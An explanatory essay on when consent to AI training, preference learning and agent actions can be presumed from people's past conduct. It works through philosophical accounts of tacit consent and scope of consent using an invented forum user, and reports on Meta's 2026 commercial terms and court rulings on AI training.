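# When Consent to AI Uses Can Be Presumed from People's Past Choices

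## What consent does and what would count as presuming it

Consent is a person's agreement that someone else may do something to them, or with something of theirs. Doctors ask for it before they operate, sexual ethics largely depends on it, and political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether it explains why anyone must obey a government. It also matters in machine learning. Developers train AI systems on text and pictures that people put online years ago, and estimate what people want from their past clicks and purchases. They also build agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that may act on a guess about what the user would allow. A developer who never asked for permission can still claim that people agreed through their actions. Presuming consent from past choices, in this broad sense, means treating earlier conduct as agreement to a later use.

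Ana, an invented forum user, posted recipes and photographs on a public forum from 2011 to 2016. She then stopped posting but never closed her account, and the posts are still there. Today she uses an AI assistant to plan meals and order groceries. Its developer would like to train a model on her old posts, learn her preferences from her behaviour, and let an agent make decisions for her, such as accepting a substitute product or a shop's new terms. Training would use her words and pictures as material, while preference learning would use her behaviour as evidence about her. The agent would act in her name, and other people would hold her to what it does.

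### A power to change what others may do

A dentist who drills into Ana's tooth without her agreement assaults her. Once she has agreed, the same drilling is treatment, because she has released the dentist from a duty to leave her alone. Philosophers call consent a normative power because it changes what others may do to you through an act intended to change it. Promising is another normative power, but it places a duty on the person who promises instead of releasing someone else from one. Duties can also change without anyone using a normative power. If Ana faints in the street, passers-by acquire a duty to help her, even though she did nothing to give them that duty.

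*The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser 2022) describes several features of consent. Consent expresses the agency of the person who gives it, in that it responds to her reasons. It has content, meaning that it is about a particular act. It makes that act permissible, where it would otherwise have been wrong, by lifting a duty that the other person owed to her. It does not remove other people's complaints. If Ana's photographs show her neighbour's children, her consent removes her own objection but not theirs.

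Consent is given to particular people for particular actions, so the question "did Ana consent?" is incomplete without both. The scope of an act of consent is the set of actions it permits. Ana may have permitted forum members to copy out her recipes and cook them, and nothing else.

Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, uses the term permissive consent for agreement that releases others from duties. The developer needs only this kind of consent from Ana for training and for preference learning. But a person who consents may give up rights, take on duties, or do both, as Hyams (2011) points out in *When Consent Doesn't Work*. An agent that orders groceries for Ana needs more than permissive consent because its orders leave her owing the shop money. So even clear permission to study her shopping would not authorize the agent to shop for her.

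*Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey) argues that people have reason to care whether others recognise their power of consent and let it guide them. On this view, consent matters even if Ana gets what she would have wanted anyway. A developer who trains on her posts and finds out afterwards that she is pleased has been lucky, because she had no say in the decision.

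### When a yes counts

In *Consent* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher A. John Simmons sets out five conditions for binding consent. The person must be competent. She must know the crucial facts or be to blame for not knowing them. She must choose voluntarily, free of coercion and exploitation. What she agrees to must be acceptable, which rules out agreeing to become a slave. And she must intend to consent and, by consenting, to change the moral relation between herself and someone else.

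Lists of validity conditions often stop at the first four and omit intention, the condition a developer will struggle most to find in Ana's forum posts. She certainly meant to post the recipes, and she meant people to read and perhaps use them. It does not follow that she meant to release a software company from any duty.

How competent a person must be to consent depends on the stakes. Hyams notes that we accept a little girl's agreement to buy a chocolate mouse, but would not accept her agreement to surgery without her parents'. If Ana was fourteen in 2011, she was old enough to share a cake recipe but possibly too young to license her photographs for every purpose. Consent must also be voluntary. In another of Hyams's examples, you push someone down a hole, and they then "agree" to pay you a million pounds for a rope. Nearly everyone thinks that agreement is invalid. Philosophers disagree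 about the milder case where a person has no decent alternative and nobody is to blame for it. An assistant that stops working unless Ana accepts preference learning may well be one of the disputed cases.

The information condition poses the greatest difficulty for old posts. According to Hyams, an act is consent only if the person knows that it counts as consent and what it counts as consent to, unless her ignorance is negligent. Other gaps in her knowledge may or may not invalidate the consent, depending largely on who caused them. Hyams imagines a company that sells maize seed without telling farmers that the seed will ruin their soil within five years, and asks whether the farmers' consent to the purchase is still valid.

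Hyams argues that the limits on consent must be explained partly by corrective justice, the principles that govern gains and losses caused by violating someone's rights. A familiar paternalist explanation is that these limits protect people from bad decisions, but Hyams objects that this doesn't explain why the source of a person's ignorance matters. A farmer who lacks a crucial fact is as likely to choose badly whether the seller hid it or the farmer failed to read the label, yet we treat the two cases differently. The objection also applies to coercion, since a person with a gun at her head may judge perfectly well that agreeing is her best option.

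For Ana, the answer depends on the date. If a forum owner changed the terms in 2023 and buried the change, the owner arguably caused her ignorance, and a developer who benefits from it is in the seed company's position. In 2011 nobody hid a plan to train a language model on her recipes. But she did not know that posting counted as agreement to training, if it did, so on Hyams's account her early posts gave no consent to it, rather than consent that someone else made invalid.

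### A state of mind or an act

Hyams assumes that consent requires an act, but many philosophers disagree. On mental accounts, consent is an attitude, which people merely report with words or gestures. Keiser collects several versions, in which the attitude is an intention that the other person do the thing (Hurd), a waiving of one's right to complain (Alexander), or a state of acquiescence (Westen). On behavioural or communicative accounts, consent is an outward act, so a private attitude changes nobody's duties.

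A dentist rarely has to choose between these theories, because a patient who is willing to be treated normally says so. A developer who predicts what Ana wants does have to choose. If consent is an attitude, a good prediction of Ana's attitude is evidence that she consents. If consent is an act, even an accurate prediction is not enough, and the developer must identify something she did, or deliberately did not do, that counted as an answer.

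Even the mental account gives the developer limited help. On Hurd's version, Ana would have to intend that the developer train on her posts, and in 2014 she had presumably never thought of it. The most generous version is Keiser's toy theory, on which a person consents to whatever she does not oppose. Someone who has never heard of AI training might pass that test. But Keiser concedes that a serious theory might have to allow for people who prefer something and still do not consent to it. If so, a preference-learning system could correctly predict everything Ana would like without establishing that she consents to any of it.

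Outward behaviour alone does not establish consent either. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), a blog survey of the debate, describes the philosopher Schnüriger's performative view, on which a person can do things that usually signify consent without performing the act of consenting. The blog's example is someone who signs a contract in a language they do not understand. If Hyams is right, whether clicking to accept unread terms is a similar case depends on whether the person's ignorance was their own fault.

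Keiser's own view is pluralist, in that attitudes and behaviour each create permissions, by separate routes and in different contexts. In some contexts, one without the other is not enough. Keiser rejects always requiring both, because that would merge two distinct moral mechanisms into one. The argument draws mainly on sexual ethics, and how far it applies to data is an open question. But when the other party is a company, there is a practical reason to lean towards requiring an act, because the developer cannot observe Ana's attitudes and profits from concluding that she is willing.

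Even honest parties can read the same yes differently. *Consent and Disagreement* (Bagchi, 2023) describes how Christopher Martorella agreed in 2019 to buy a property. His wife was arranging the mortgage when she was hospitalized with COVID-19. He could not complete the purchase on time, and a Massachusetts court let the seller keep a deposit of more than $180,000. The seller took his yes to be unconditional, but Martorella did not. Bagchi explains that the person who consents knows her own reasons and expectations, while the person who receives consent must rely mostly on its outward sign, so each uses the version of consent they can apply with the facts they have. One ambiguity Bagchi identifies is how long consent lasts. The developer sees posts that are still online, while Ana may remember sharing recipes with some fellow cooks and then losing interest.

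### Five kinds of consent a developer might claim

A developer who says that Ana consented could mean any of the following.

| Kind | The developer's claim | What must be true of Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | She said yes. | She agreed in words, or by an act whose settled meaning is "yes", such as ticking a box, and her yes covers this use. |
| Tacit consent | Her silence or conduct was a yes. | She actually agreed, in a situation where people understand that silence or conduct as an answer. |
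| Hypothetical consent | She would have said yes. | She did not agree, but would have under stated conditions, for example if someone had informed her and asked. |
| Normative consent | She ought to have said yes. | She did not agree, but morality required her to, so refusing would have been wrong. |
| Presumed consent | We count her in unless she objects. | She has not objected. Whether she agrees remains open. |

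Only express and tacit consent consist of something Ana herself did, though John Locke thought that merely travelling a country's roads was enough for tacit consent to its government. Simmons denies that a majority can consent for someone who never gave it that authority, so a forum poll in favour of AI training would not bind Ana.

Simmons thinks hypothetical consent is a genuine appeal to consent only when it concerns what a person would have agreed to had they been able, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim. This version doesn't apply to Ana, because she is awake and the developer of her assistant can ask her on screen. Simmons sees other appeals to what people would have agreed to as arguments that the arrangement is a good one, though the philosopher David Enoch disagrees with dismissing them this way.

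### Agreeing, not minding, and not needing to ask

The five kinds are easier to tell apart once we separate three claims about Ana: that she agreed, that she would not mind, and that the developer does not need her agreement. Someone who says "The posts were public" could be making any of these claims. They might mean that Ana gave everyone permission by posting in public, that people who post in public generally do not mind reuse, or that nobody has a right to control what others do with public material.

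These claims need different evidence. The claim that Ana agreed is about the past, so the developer has to identify the act by which she consented and show that it was valid and broad enough to cover the use. The claim that she would not mind is about her attitudes, and surveys or her behaviour might support it. It does not establish that she would agree if asked, because a person can be untroubled by a use and still refuse it or name a price. The claim that the developer does not need her agreement is about her rights, or about what outweighs them, and facts about her wishes are not enough to establish it.

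Keiser gives an example of each way agreement can be unnecessary. I can water my own houseplants without your consent because you have no claim over them. I can also take your car without asking to drive a sick child to hospital. You do have a claim over the car, and I might even wrong you by taking it, but the child's need justifies it.

Presuming consent is different from both. Someone who presumes that Ana agrees is making a guess that she can correct, and if she says no, they no longer have permission. Someone who thinks her agreement is unnecessary can carry on despite her refusal. Asking a developer what would happen if Ana objected can therefore help show which view they hold. But a developer who thinks her consent is unnecessary may still stop out of courtesy, or because a law gives her a right to object even to uses that never required her consent.

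Fair use in US copyright law allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. If the use is fair, the owner had no right against it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows some uses of personal data on the basis of "legitimate interests". It lists this basis separately from consent, which it defines as requiring a clear affirmative act. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests must weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Even if either argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the people whose work or data was used agreed to anything.

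*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had not settled by November 2026 whether AI training is fair use. In the first appellate ruling, on 29 September, the Third Circuit found against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The judges made clear that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that two district court rulings from June 2025, on Anthropic's and Meta's use of books for training, were also limited to the facts of each case.

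Developers in Europe often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training AI, though lawyers dispute whether they may. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would write this practice into the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the change is not yet law and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The campaign group noyb opposes the change and warns in *AI* (2026) that it would reach people who were never customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point. Its first generative AI case has so far produced only a non-binding opinion, and Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reports that the case concerns press publishers' rights.

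## Tacit consent: when conduct or silence counts as agreement

A developer who cannot show that Ana said yes may argue that she agreed by what she did. This argument is familiar in political philosophy. Almost nobody has ever promised to obey their state, so anyone who thinks governments need the consent of the governed has to find it in things people do anyway, such as living somewhere or using the roads.

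### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a country tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. He includes landowners, people who lodge there for a week, and even someone "barely travelling freely on the highway", so in effect everyone inside the borders consents.

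Locke counts even walking along a road as tacit consent to a country's laws, but this consent is temporary, so it does not easily support treating a post on a public forum as consent to whatever later happens to public posts. In section 121, he explains that the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell the land, leave and join another country. Someone who has expressly joined a commonwealth can normally never leave it. In section 122, Locke compares the tacit consenter to a guest who stays with a family for a while and must follow the rules of the house but does not become one of the family.

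Ana stopped using the forum in 2016. If reading and posting there counted as "enjoyment" in Locke's sense, then on his account anything she tacitly agreed to lapsed ten years ago. The developer could answer that her open account is like land she still owns, so her consent continues. Even if that is right, Locke's traveller owes obedience to the government whose road he is using, and the developer supplied none of the benefits Ana got from the forum.

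Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), raises two objections to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. One is that we can infer consent from someone's conduct only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance to their ruler by birth. Hume argues that it would be absurd to treat their staying as a choice when they deny having made one.

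Hume's other objection is that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He says we might as well claim that a man on a ship freely consents to the captain's authority by remaining on board, although others carried him there while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

Hume's passenger, carried onto the ship asleep, is a poor comparison for Ana's old posts, because she chose to join the forum and could have left without losing much more than some recipe threads. His objection that people can't tacitly consent unless they believe the matter depends on their choice is more damaging to the developer, because in 2014 Ana did not imagine that AI training depended on any choice of hers. Hume doesn't deny that tacit consent exists, and his truest case is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning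 about its government and laws. The nearest equivalent online is someone who reads a site's terms, understands them and then signs up.

### When silence is an answer

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, sets out when silence amounts to consent, revising a paper he published in 1976. In his example, Chairman Jones ends a board meeting by announcing that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" By staying silent, the board members give Jones a right to move the meeting and take on an obligation to attend on Tuesday.

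For Simmons, "tacit" describes how people give consent, not how strongly it binds them. Silence in the boardroom expresses consent as much as shouting "aye" would. Like any other consent, tacit consent must be intentional, though it need not be sincere. Simmons therefore lists five conditions that silence must meet, in addition to the conditions for any kind of consent.

| Condition for silence to count | How a board meeting could fail it |
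|---|---|
| It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this. | A member is asleep or does not hear Jones. |
| The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so. | A member does not understand the procedure. |
| It is clear when that period ends. | A member thinks she can still object next week. |
| The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy. | Objectors must turn a perfect back handspring. |
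| Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences. | Jones, who is also the local magistrate, dismisses and imprisons objectors. |

If a meeting fails any of the first three conditions, a member may be silent only because she has misunderstood something. The conditions on ease and consequences deal with members who understand but cannot object, or are afraid to. These two conditions are fairly easy to meet, since Simmons still counts silence as consent when members are merely nervous about speaking to Jones or worry that he won't give them a lift to the station.

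Simmons makes one exception, for silence that doesn't meet these conditions but that the person confirms she meant as consent. This helps the developer little, since anyone willing to ask Ana what her silence meant could ask for her permission instead.

A state may never be able to meet all five conditions. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates says that any adult who disliked Athens could take his property and leave, and that those who stayed had thereby agreed to obey. Joseph Tussman, a modern defender of this idea whom Simmons discusses, argues that staying can be voluntary even though emigration is unpleasant, because inconvenience does not make staying necessary. Simmons replies that a state could help poor people leave but could not let them take their home, family and friends with them. For most people, emigration would be at least a small disaster, so staying may never be a sign of consent.

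This argument about how hard it is to leave applies to online services too. Someone leaving a social network can often download her photographs, but she cannot take her audience with her. How much that matters depends on what she used the network for. Ana would have missed her forum a little, whereas a shop that finds its customers through Facebook might have to close if it left.

### Acts that express consent and acts that only suggest it

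Simmons argues that Locke confused signs of consent with acts that merely "imply" it. An act is a sign of consent if, given the context and shared conventions, it counts as expressing an intention to consent. Almost any act can be a sign of consent under the right conventions, including walking down a road. An act that merely implies consent is related to consenting in some way, but the person who does it has not consented.

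Simmons distinguishes three ways this can happen, and a developer could apply each to Ana. First, an act may show that a person would have consented if asked. Suppose Ana ended every recipe with "Please share!" A developer might infer that she would have welcomed AI training too. Whether or not that inference is correct, it supports a claim about hypothetical consent, not tacit consent.

An act may also be pointless unless the person is ready to consent. Simmons's example is someone who lectures on how only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. If Ana had written posts urging everyone to let AI learn from the web, it would be odd for her to refuse, but writing them would not mean she had agreed to anything.

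Finally, an act may bind someone as if she had consented. Players who join a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though they never agreed to. Simmons thinks this is what Locke noticed about people who benefit from a country's roads and police. If they owe anything in return, they owe it out of fairness or gratitude.

The developer can best apply this idea to what Ana does today. Her assistant may work well partly because its developer trained it on other people's posts, so perhaps she ought to contribute hers. Simmons examines a principle of this kind, which John Rawls called fair play. It holds that people who accept the benefits of a just and mutually beneficial scheme of cooperation must do their part in it. Accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have benefited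 without accepting anything.

Ana chose to use the assistant, but the people whose posts were used to build it were probably not cooperating in a scheme, since nobody had told them about one. Ana may also already be paying for the service. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that she owes a contribution, not that she agreed to make one, just as someone can owe a friend a favour without having promised it.

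Simmons treats consent as an act rather than an attitude. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary of the 1976 paper, gives the example of a person who consents to a proposal she doesn't approve of because she is embarrassed to be the only one against it. For the same reason, Simmons rejects a popular argument that residence could never be consent because spies and outlaws live in a country too. An outlaw can consent to a government and then break its laws. Ana's dislike of AI companies therefore does not prove that she never consented.

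### "Ana posted in public, so she agreed"

The developer's argument might run as follows.

1. Ana posted in public from 2011 to 2016 and has left her posts up.
2. At the time, people understood posting in public as a way of agreeing that others could use the posts, including to train AI.
3. Ana knew this and posted anyway.
4. She could easily have refused, at little cost to herself.
5. So Ana tacitly agreed to training.

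The first premise is true. The fourth is largely true too, if refusing means not posting. People don't need a recipe forum the way they need a country, so the consequences of staying away were tolerable. But if she would have wanted to share her recipes with people and refuse them to AI developers, the forum gave her no way to do that.

It is also hard to identify a period in which she could have objected. Nobody told Ana that one had started or when it would end, though the developer might say that it ran from her first post until training began. Even during that time, deleting a post after a developer had copied it would have been too late for that copy. Ana was like a board member who learns that Thursday's meeting has been moved only when she arrives for it.

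The decisive problem is with the second and third premises. Nobody had asked Ana about AI training, so posting a recipe could not be her answer. The silence of Jones's colleagues counted as agreement only because he had just invited objections. If they had stayed silent while he read out the sales figures, they would not have agreed to anything. Posting does have a settled meaning, roughly that other people may read the post. It could also have meant consent to AI training only if people had shared a convention connecting the two, and in 2014 few forum users had any reason to think about AI training.

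A good reply to this objection is that Ana faced a broader question, even if she never faced one about training in particular. When she opened her account, the forum presumably asked her to accept its terms, and such terms often grant wide rights over what users post. She also knew that machines read public pages. Search engines had been copying and indexing the web for years, and she may well have found the forum through one. On this view, she agreed to a wide class of machine uses that later came to include training.

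Whether a licence can cover uses that nobody had yet invented is a separate problem. Even if the forum's terms were broad enough, the reply depends on what Ana knew. She expressly accepted the terms by ticking the box, but if she had no idea what they contained, it is unclear how much she agreed to.

Some philosophers would require less of Ana than Simmons does. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* describes a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People enter to enjoy the park, rarely to take on an obligation. Raz therefore defines consent by what people believe. A person consents if she acts in the belief that her act will change what others may or must do, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. So Ana could consent to a website's terms without caring about them,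 as long as she held these beliefs about her act.

In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward goes further and challenges the requirement of awareness. He changes Simmons's example so that one board member has stopped listening. She seems bound by the new meeting time too, because listening was her job and the others were entitled to rely on her silence. A platform could make the same argument about users who tick a box without reading the page behind it.

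The comparison works only if users can reasonably be expected to read the page. Jones's announcement took a few seconds, and his colleagues had come to the meeting to hear such announcements. If Jones knew that nearly all of them were wearing headphones, he could not rely on their silence, even if they should have taken the headphones off. So the reply depends on how many users read terms and what they believe about machines that read public pages.

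### What users know

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested the first in an experiment reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They invited 543 university students to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. About three quarters chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it would have taken about half an hour. All the students saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Although the terms included a clause under which users would give up their first-born child as payment, 93% of the students agreed to them.

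The researchers counted 98% of participants as having missed that clause and another about passing their data to employers and the US National Security Agency. This figure may be a little too high, because it relies on the concerns that students mentioned afterwards, and some may have noticed the child clause but taken it for a joke. Students in a study also have less reason to read carefully than people who are putting years of work on a site. But the reading times do not depend on what students mentioned, and hardly anybody can take in a 15-minute document in 51 seconds.

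Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes studied the second question in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), a survey of 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, even though Twitter was one of the most public sites on the web and such use was already common. The survey was small and exploratory, and it asked about academic research rather than commercial AI. But it took place only two years after Ana's last post. If many Twitter users in 2018 did not know that researchers were studying their tweets, it is hard to believe that everyone on a recipe forum in 2014 foresaw AI training.

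People know more about AI training now, but they don't seem to read terms much more. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of US adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies. Someone who opens a forum account in 2026 probably has some idea that developers train models on public posts, even if she has never read a licence. The developer's reply is therefore stronger for new posts than for old ones.

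Even for new posts, though, knowing that something happens is different from agreeing to it. People who park in a city know that thieves break into cars, but they don't agree to the break-ins. The developer needs a shared understanding that posting in public gives permission. Widespread knowledge of AI training could help such an understanding develop, but users could equally know about the practice, resent it and post anyway because their friends are there.

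Two recent accounts of tacit consent have weaker requirements than Simmons's. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, applies ordinary legal reasoning to Locke and treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented. The developer would then not have to prove what Ana was thinking. But the presumption must first be reasonable, and the evidence about users counts against that for posts as old as hers.

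Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which seems to fit Ana's case. But the definition is part of a theory of what makes governments legitimate, and a government must have one set of laws for everybody, whereas a developer can leave Ana's recipes out. Ana also could not have dissented before she learned that training was happening.

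### Meta's commercial terms

In autumn 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, tried to write a broad permission into its terms for businesses. Meta has a stronger case for tacit consent than the developer has from Ana's old posts, because there was a written clause with a starting date, and many of the people affected knew about both.

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, first reported on the new terms on October 15, two weeks before they were due to take effect. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the crawling clause, under which businesses would "authorize" Meta, or anyone acting for it, to use automated software to collect content from websites "associated with your products or services" and to return periodically for updates. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*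 (Cole, 2026) quotes another sentence that would have let Meta use "any content" from those sites to "develop, improve, research, train" and maintain its products.

*Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Nieman Lab report that the terms covered businesses that manage pages or groups, run advertisements, send marketing messages or use Meta's business dashboard. Three legal experts told Nieman Lab that Meta could use the terms to argue that it is allowed to scrape news sites and train AI on their content. Heer could see no way to opt out except by deleting the account.

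The clause also extended to web pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's services. Read literally, this would include pages that a business did not own. If a kitchen shop posted a link to Ana's old forum, the clause would treat the shop as having authorized Meta to crawl the forum, even though the shop cannot waive Ana's objections for her.

Meta began scaling back the terms almost immediately. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reports that on October 16 the company removed the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Meta said the crawling terms had only ever applied to its ads and business products. Critics were not reassured, and Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, points out that the word "develop" remained. Heer (2026), in *Meta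 Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, notes that legal experts told Nieman Lab the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages.

On October 23, Meta postponed the change to November 20. Five days later, it promised to consult publishers first and said this might delay the terms further. That same day, the Oslo District Court granted the Norwegian media industry a temporary injunction suspending the terms, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), published by MBL, the industry's trade association. Cole reports that 180 media companies backed the case. A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction, and neither ruling is a final judgment.

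The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation into Meta on October 30. It is concerned that Meta's terms could let the company use businesses' content, including for AI features, without letting them choose whether or how. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* that Meta replied that it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach". On November 5, Meta took down the preview of the new terms and paused them without setting a new date.

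Suppose Ana now sells jam through a Facebook page and keeps recipes on her own website. If the original terms had taken effect on October 30 and she had kept her page, would she have tacitly agreed to let Meta train on those recipes?

Simmons's requirement that the period for objecting have a clear end is the easiest to meet, because October 30 was a definite date. His requirement that Ana know what she is being asked is harder to meet. If she had read the terms, she could have learned from the word "authorize" that Meta wanted permission. But outside lawyers thought the permission might cover AI training on whole websites, while Meta said it covered only ads and business products. Meta took "train" out of the terms but left "develop," which did not settle the disagreement. If Meta was right, a business that kept its account would not have agreed to general AI training, because Meta was not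 asking for that. If the lawyers were right, many businesses would have misunderstood what Meta was asking.

Simmons also requires a known and reasonably easy way to object. Ana could refuse the terms only by closing her account, since complaining to a journalist or a senator would not have exempted her from them. Closing an account may be easy in that it takes a few minutes, but it is a strange way to object to one clause. It is as if Jones had told his board that anyone who preferred Thursday could resign. Simmons mentions resignation, with the loss of company benefits, as a case that would fail the conditions on both ease and consequences.

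Leaving Facebook would hurt some businesses more than others. A supermarket chain could close its page and lose little. If Ana finds most of her customers through Facebook, closing her page could end her business, which puts her much closer to Hume's peasant than she was on the recipe forum. The CMA says thousands of UK businesses rely on Meta's services to reach customers. Tussman would presumably answer that Facebook is merely convenient and that a business which stays has made its choice. That is probably true of some businesses. But Meta could not have told from continued use which businesses had consented, because those that stayed willingly and those that had no alternative both kept their accounts.

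The CMA will decide whether Meta holds a dominant position and, if so, whether the terms abuse it. That question is related to consent because dominance depends partly on whether customers have alternatives, which also determines how hard it is for them to leave. But a competition ruling for or against Meta would not establish whether any business consented.

Publishers who protested pose a further difficulty for Meta because they were not silent. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal" the day after the first report. Hume thought it absurd to infer a choice that a person "expressly, in this case, renounces and disclaims", and a publisher that objected loudly while keeping its account seems to be in that position. Meta could reply that nobody may use a service while rejecting its conditions. This reply has some force, since a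 diner can't avoid the bill by announcing before the meal that she does not agree to pay. But she owes the money as a matter of fairness, because she ate the food knowing its price. To use the same reasoning, Meta would have to show that access to a publisher's whole website is a fair exchange for a business account. Critics doubted this, partly because Meta was not offering to pay for the material, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

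The pause left Meta's existing terms in force. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, found that the current advertising terms already let the company crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The investigation described in the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) covers existing terms, and the regulator expects to gather its first evidence until January 2027. Publishers, trade groups and politicians on several continents had fought the October terms within days of hearing about them. If the advertising terms already contained a similar permission, advertisers had probably not objected earlier because few had noticed it, and Simmons would not count their silence as consent.

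## Whether agreeing to publication covers uses invented later

In 2012 Ana took a photograph of herself holding a plum cake and posted it on the forum. In 2026 a developer uses it to train an image model, a system that produces new pictures from written requests. If posting the photograph counted as consent to anything, Ana at least consented to other people viewing it and to their browsers copying it so that they could. Whether she also consented to the developer training on it depends on the scope of her consent.

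### What she meant and what others could take her to mean

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) compares three accounts of what determines the scope of consent. The simplest is that consent covers whatever the person intends to permit. This suits philosophers who think consent is purely an attitude, as Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) do in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. One reason for it is that there would be little point in controlling whether you consent if you could not also control what you consent to.

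Ana had no thoughts about image models in 2012, but she may still have permitted training on her photograph. If you tell a house guest to eat anything in the fridge, he may eat a cheese you had forgotten about, because you meant to permit a whole class of things. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of Dougherty's book, describes such intentions as dividing possible actions into those the person means to permit and the rest. The developer therefore has permission only if Ana's intention was very broad, such as letting anyone do anything with the photograph. She more likely meant to let people look at it, save it and perhaps show it to a friend. If her intention was too vague to include training, the developer has no permission on this account.

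Another account, which Woodard describes in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, also requires communication. It limits consent to actions that the other party correctly understands the person as intending to permit. Ana was communicating with people who read the forum. The developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collected her photograph without anyone at the company reading the thread, so nobody there understood her to be permitting anything. This account may be too strict, since it would also imply that she did not consent to her page being used by the search engine that brought readers to it.

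Dougherty rejects both accounts because they make scope depend on the consenter's intention. Woodard gives an example of the problem. A friend is going to stay in your summer home, and you tell her, "Please, bring your dog!" You think she has a golden retriever, but she has a Labrador. She may bring the Labrador, even if you privately wanted to keep Labradors out.

Dougherty's own account concerns what the other party could reasonably take the person to mean. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. An action falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if three things are true:

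1. She has consented and has not withdrawn her consent.
2. The evidence available to the other party sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant to cover this action.
3. The evidence they would have after making the enquiries they ought to make also supports it.

Evidence counts only if both sides must reasonably accept that it is relevant to what she meant. How much evidence is needed depends partly on what would happen if they misunderstood her.

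In Ana's case the evidence includes the thread, the forum's customs and terms, and what people generally knew in 2012. Unless the terms were unusually clear, little of this suggests that she meant to cover training. Under the second condition, weak evidence of what she meant is insufficient even if the developer cannot write to billions of people to ask. That difficulty is relevant to the third condition, because it affects whether anyone has a duty to ask.

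Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle lets the scope of consent change while the person who gave it does nothing. A patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and it is unclear whether he means to include a biopsy. The doctor then learns more about how he speaks and works out that he did. On Dougherty's principle, his consent did not cover the biopsy when he spoke but covers it now. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. Under either theory, a developer does something wrong if it trains on a photograph with doubtful permission and doesn't check. The theories differ on whether the wrong is using the photograph without consent or being reckless about consent the developer may have had.

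Woodard makes the more practical complaint that people who disagree about scope will also disagree about which evidence it is reasonable to rely on. The developer thinks everyone in 2012 knew that machines read the web, while Ana thinks she was chatting with other cooks. To decide between them, we need an account of what people are entitled to expect in a particular setting.

### Norms that travel with information

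Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers such an account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which tries to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. The usual answer had been that people give up their privacy when they go out in public. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, every social setting has norms about what information people may share and where it may go next. A blog post, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to tell a doctor about your physical condition, but your salary is none of the doctor's business. Nissenbaum holds that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", so these norms apply in public places too.

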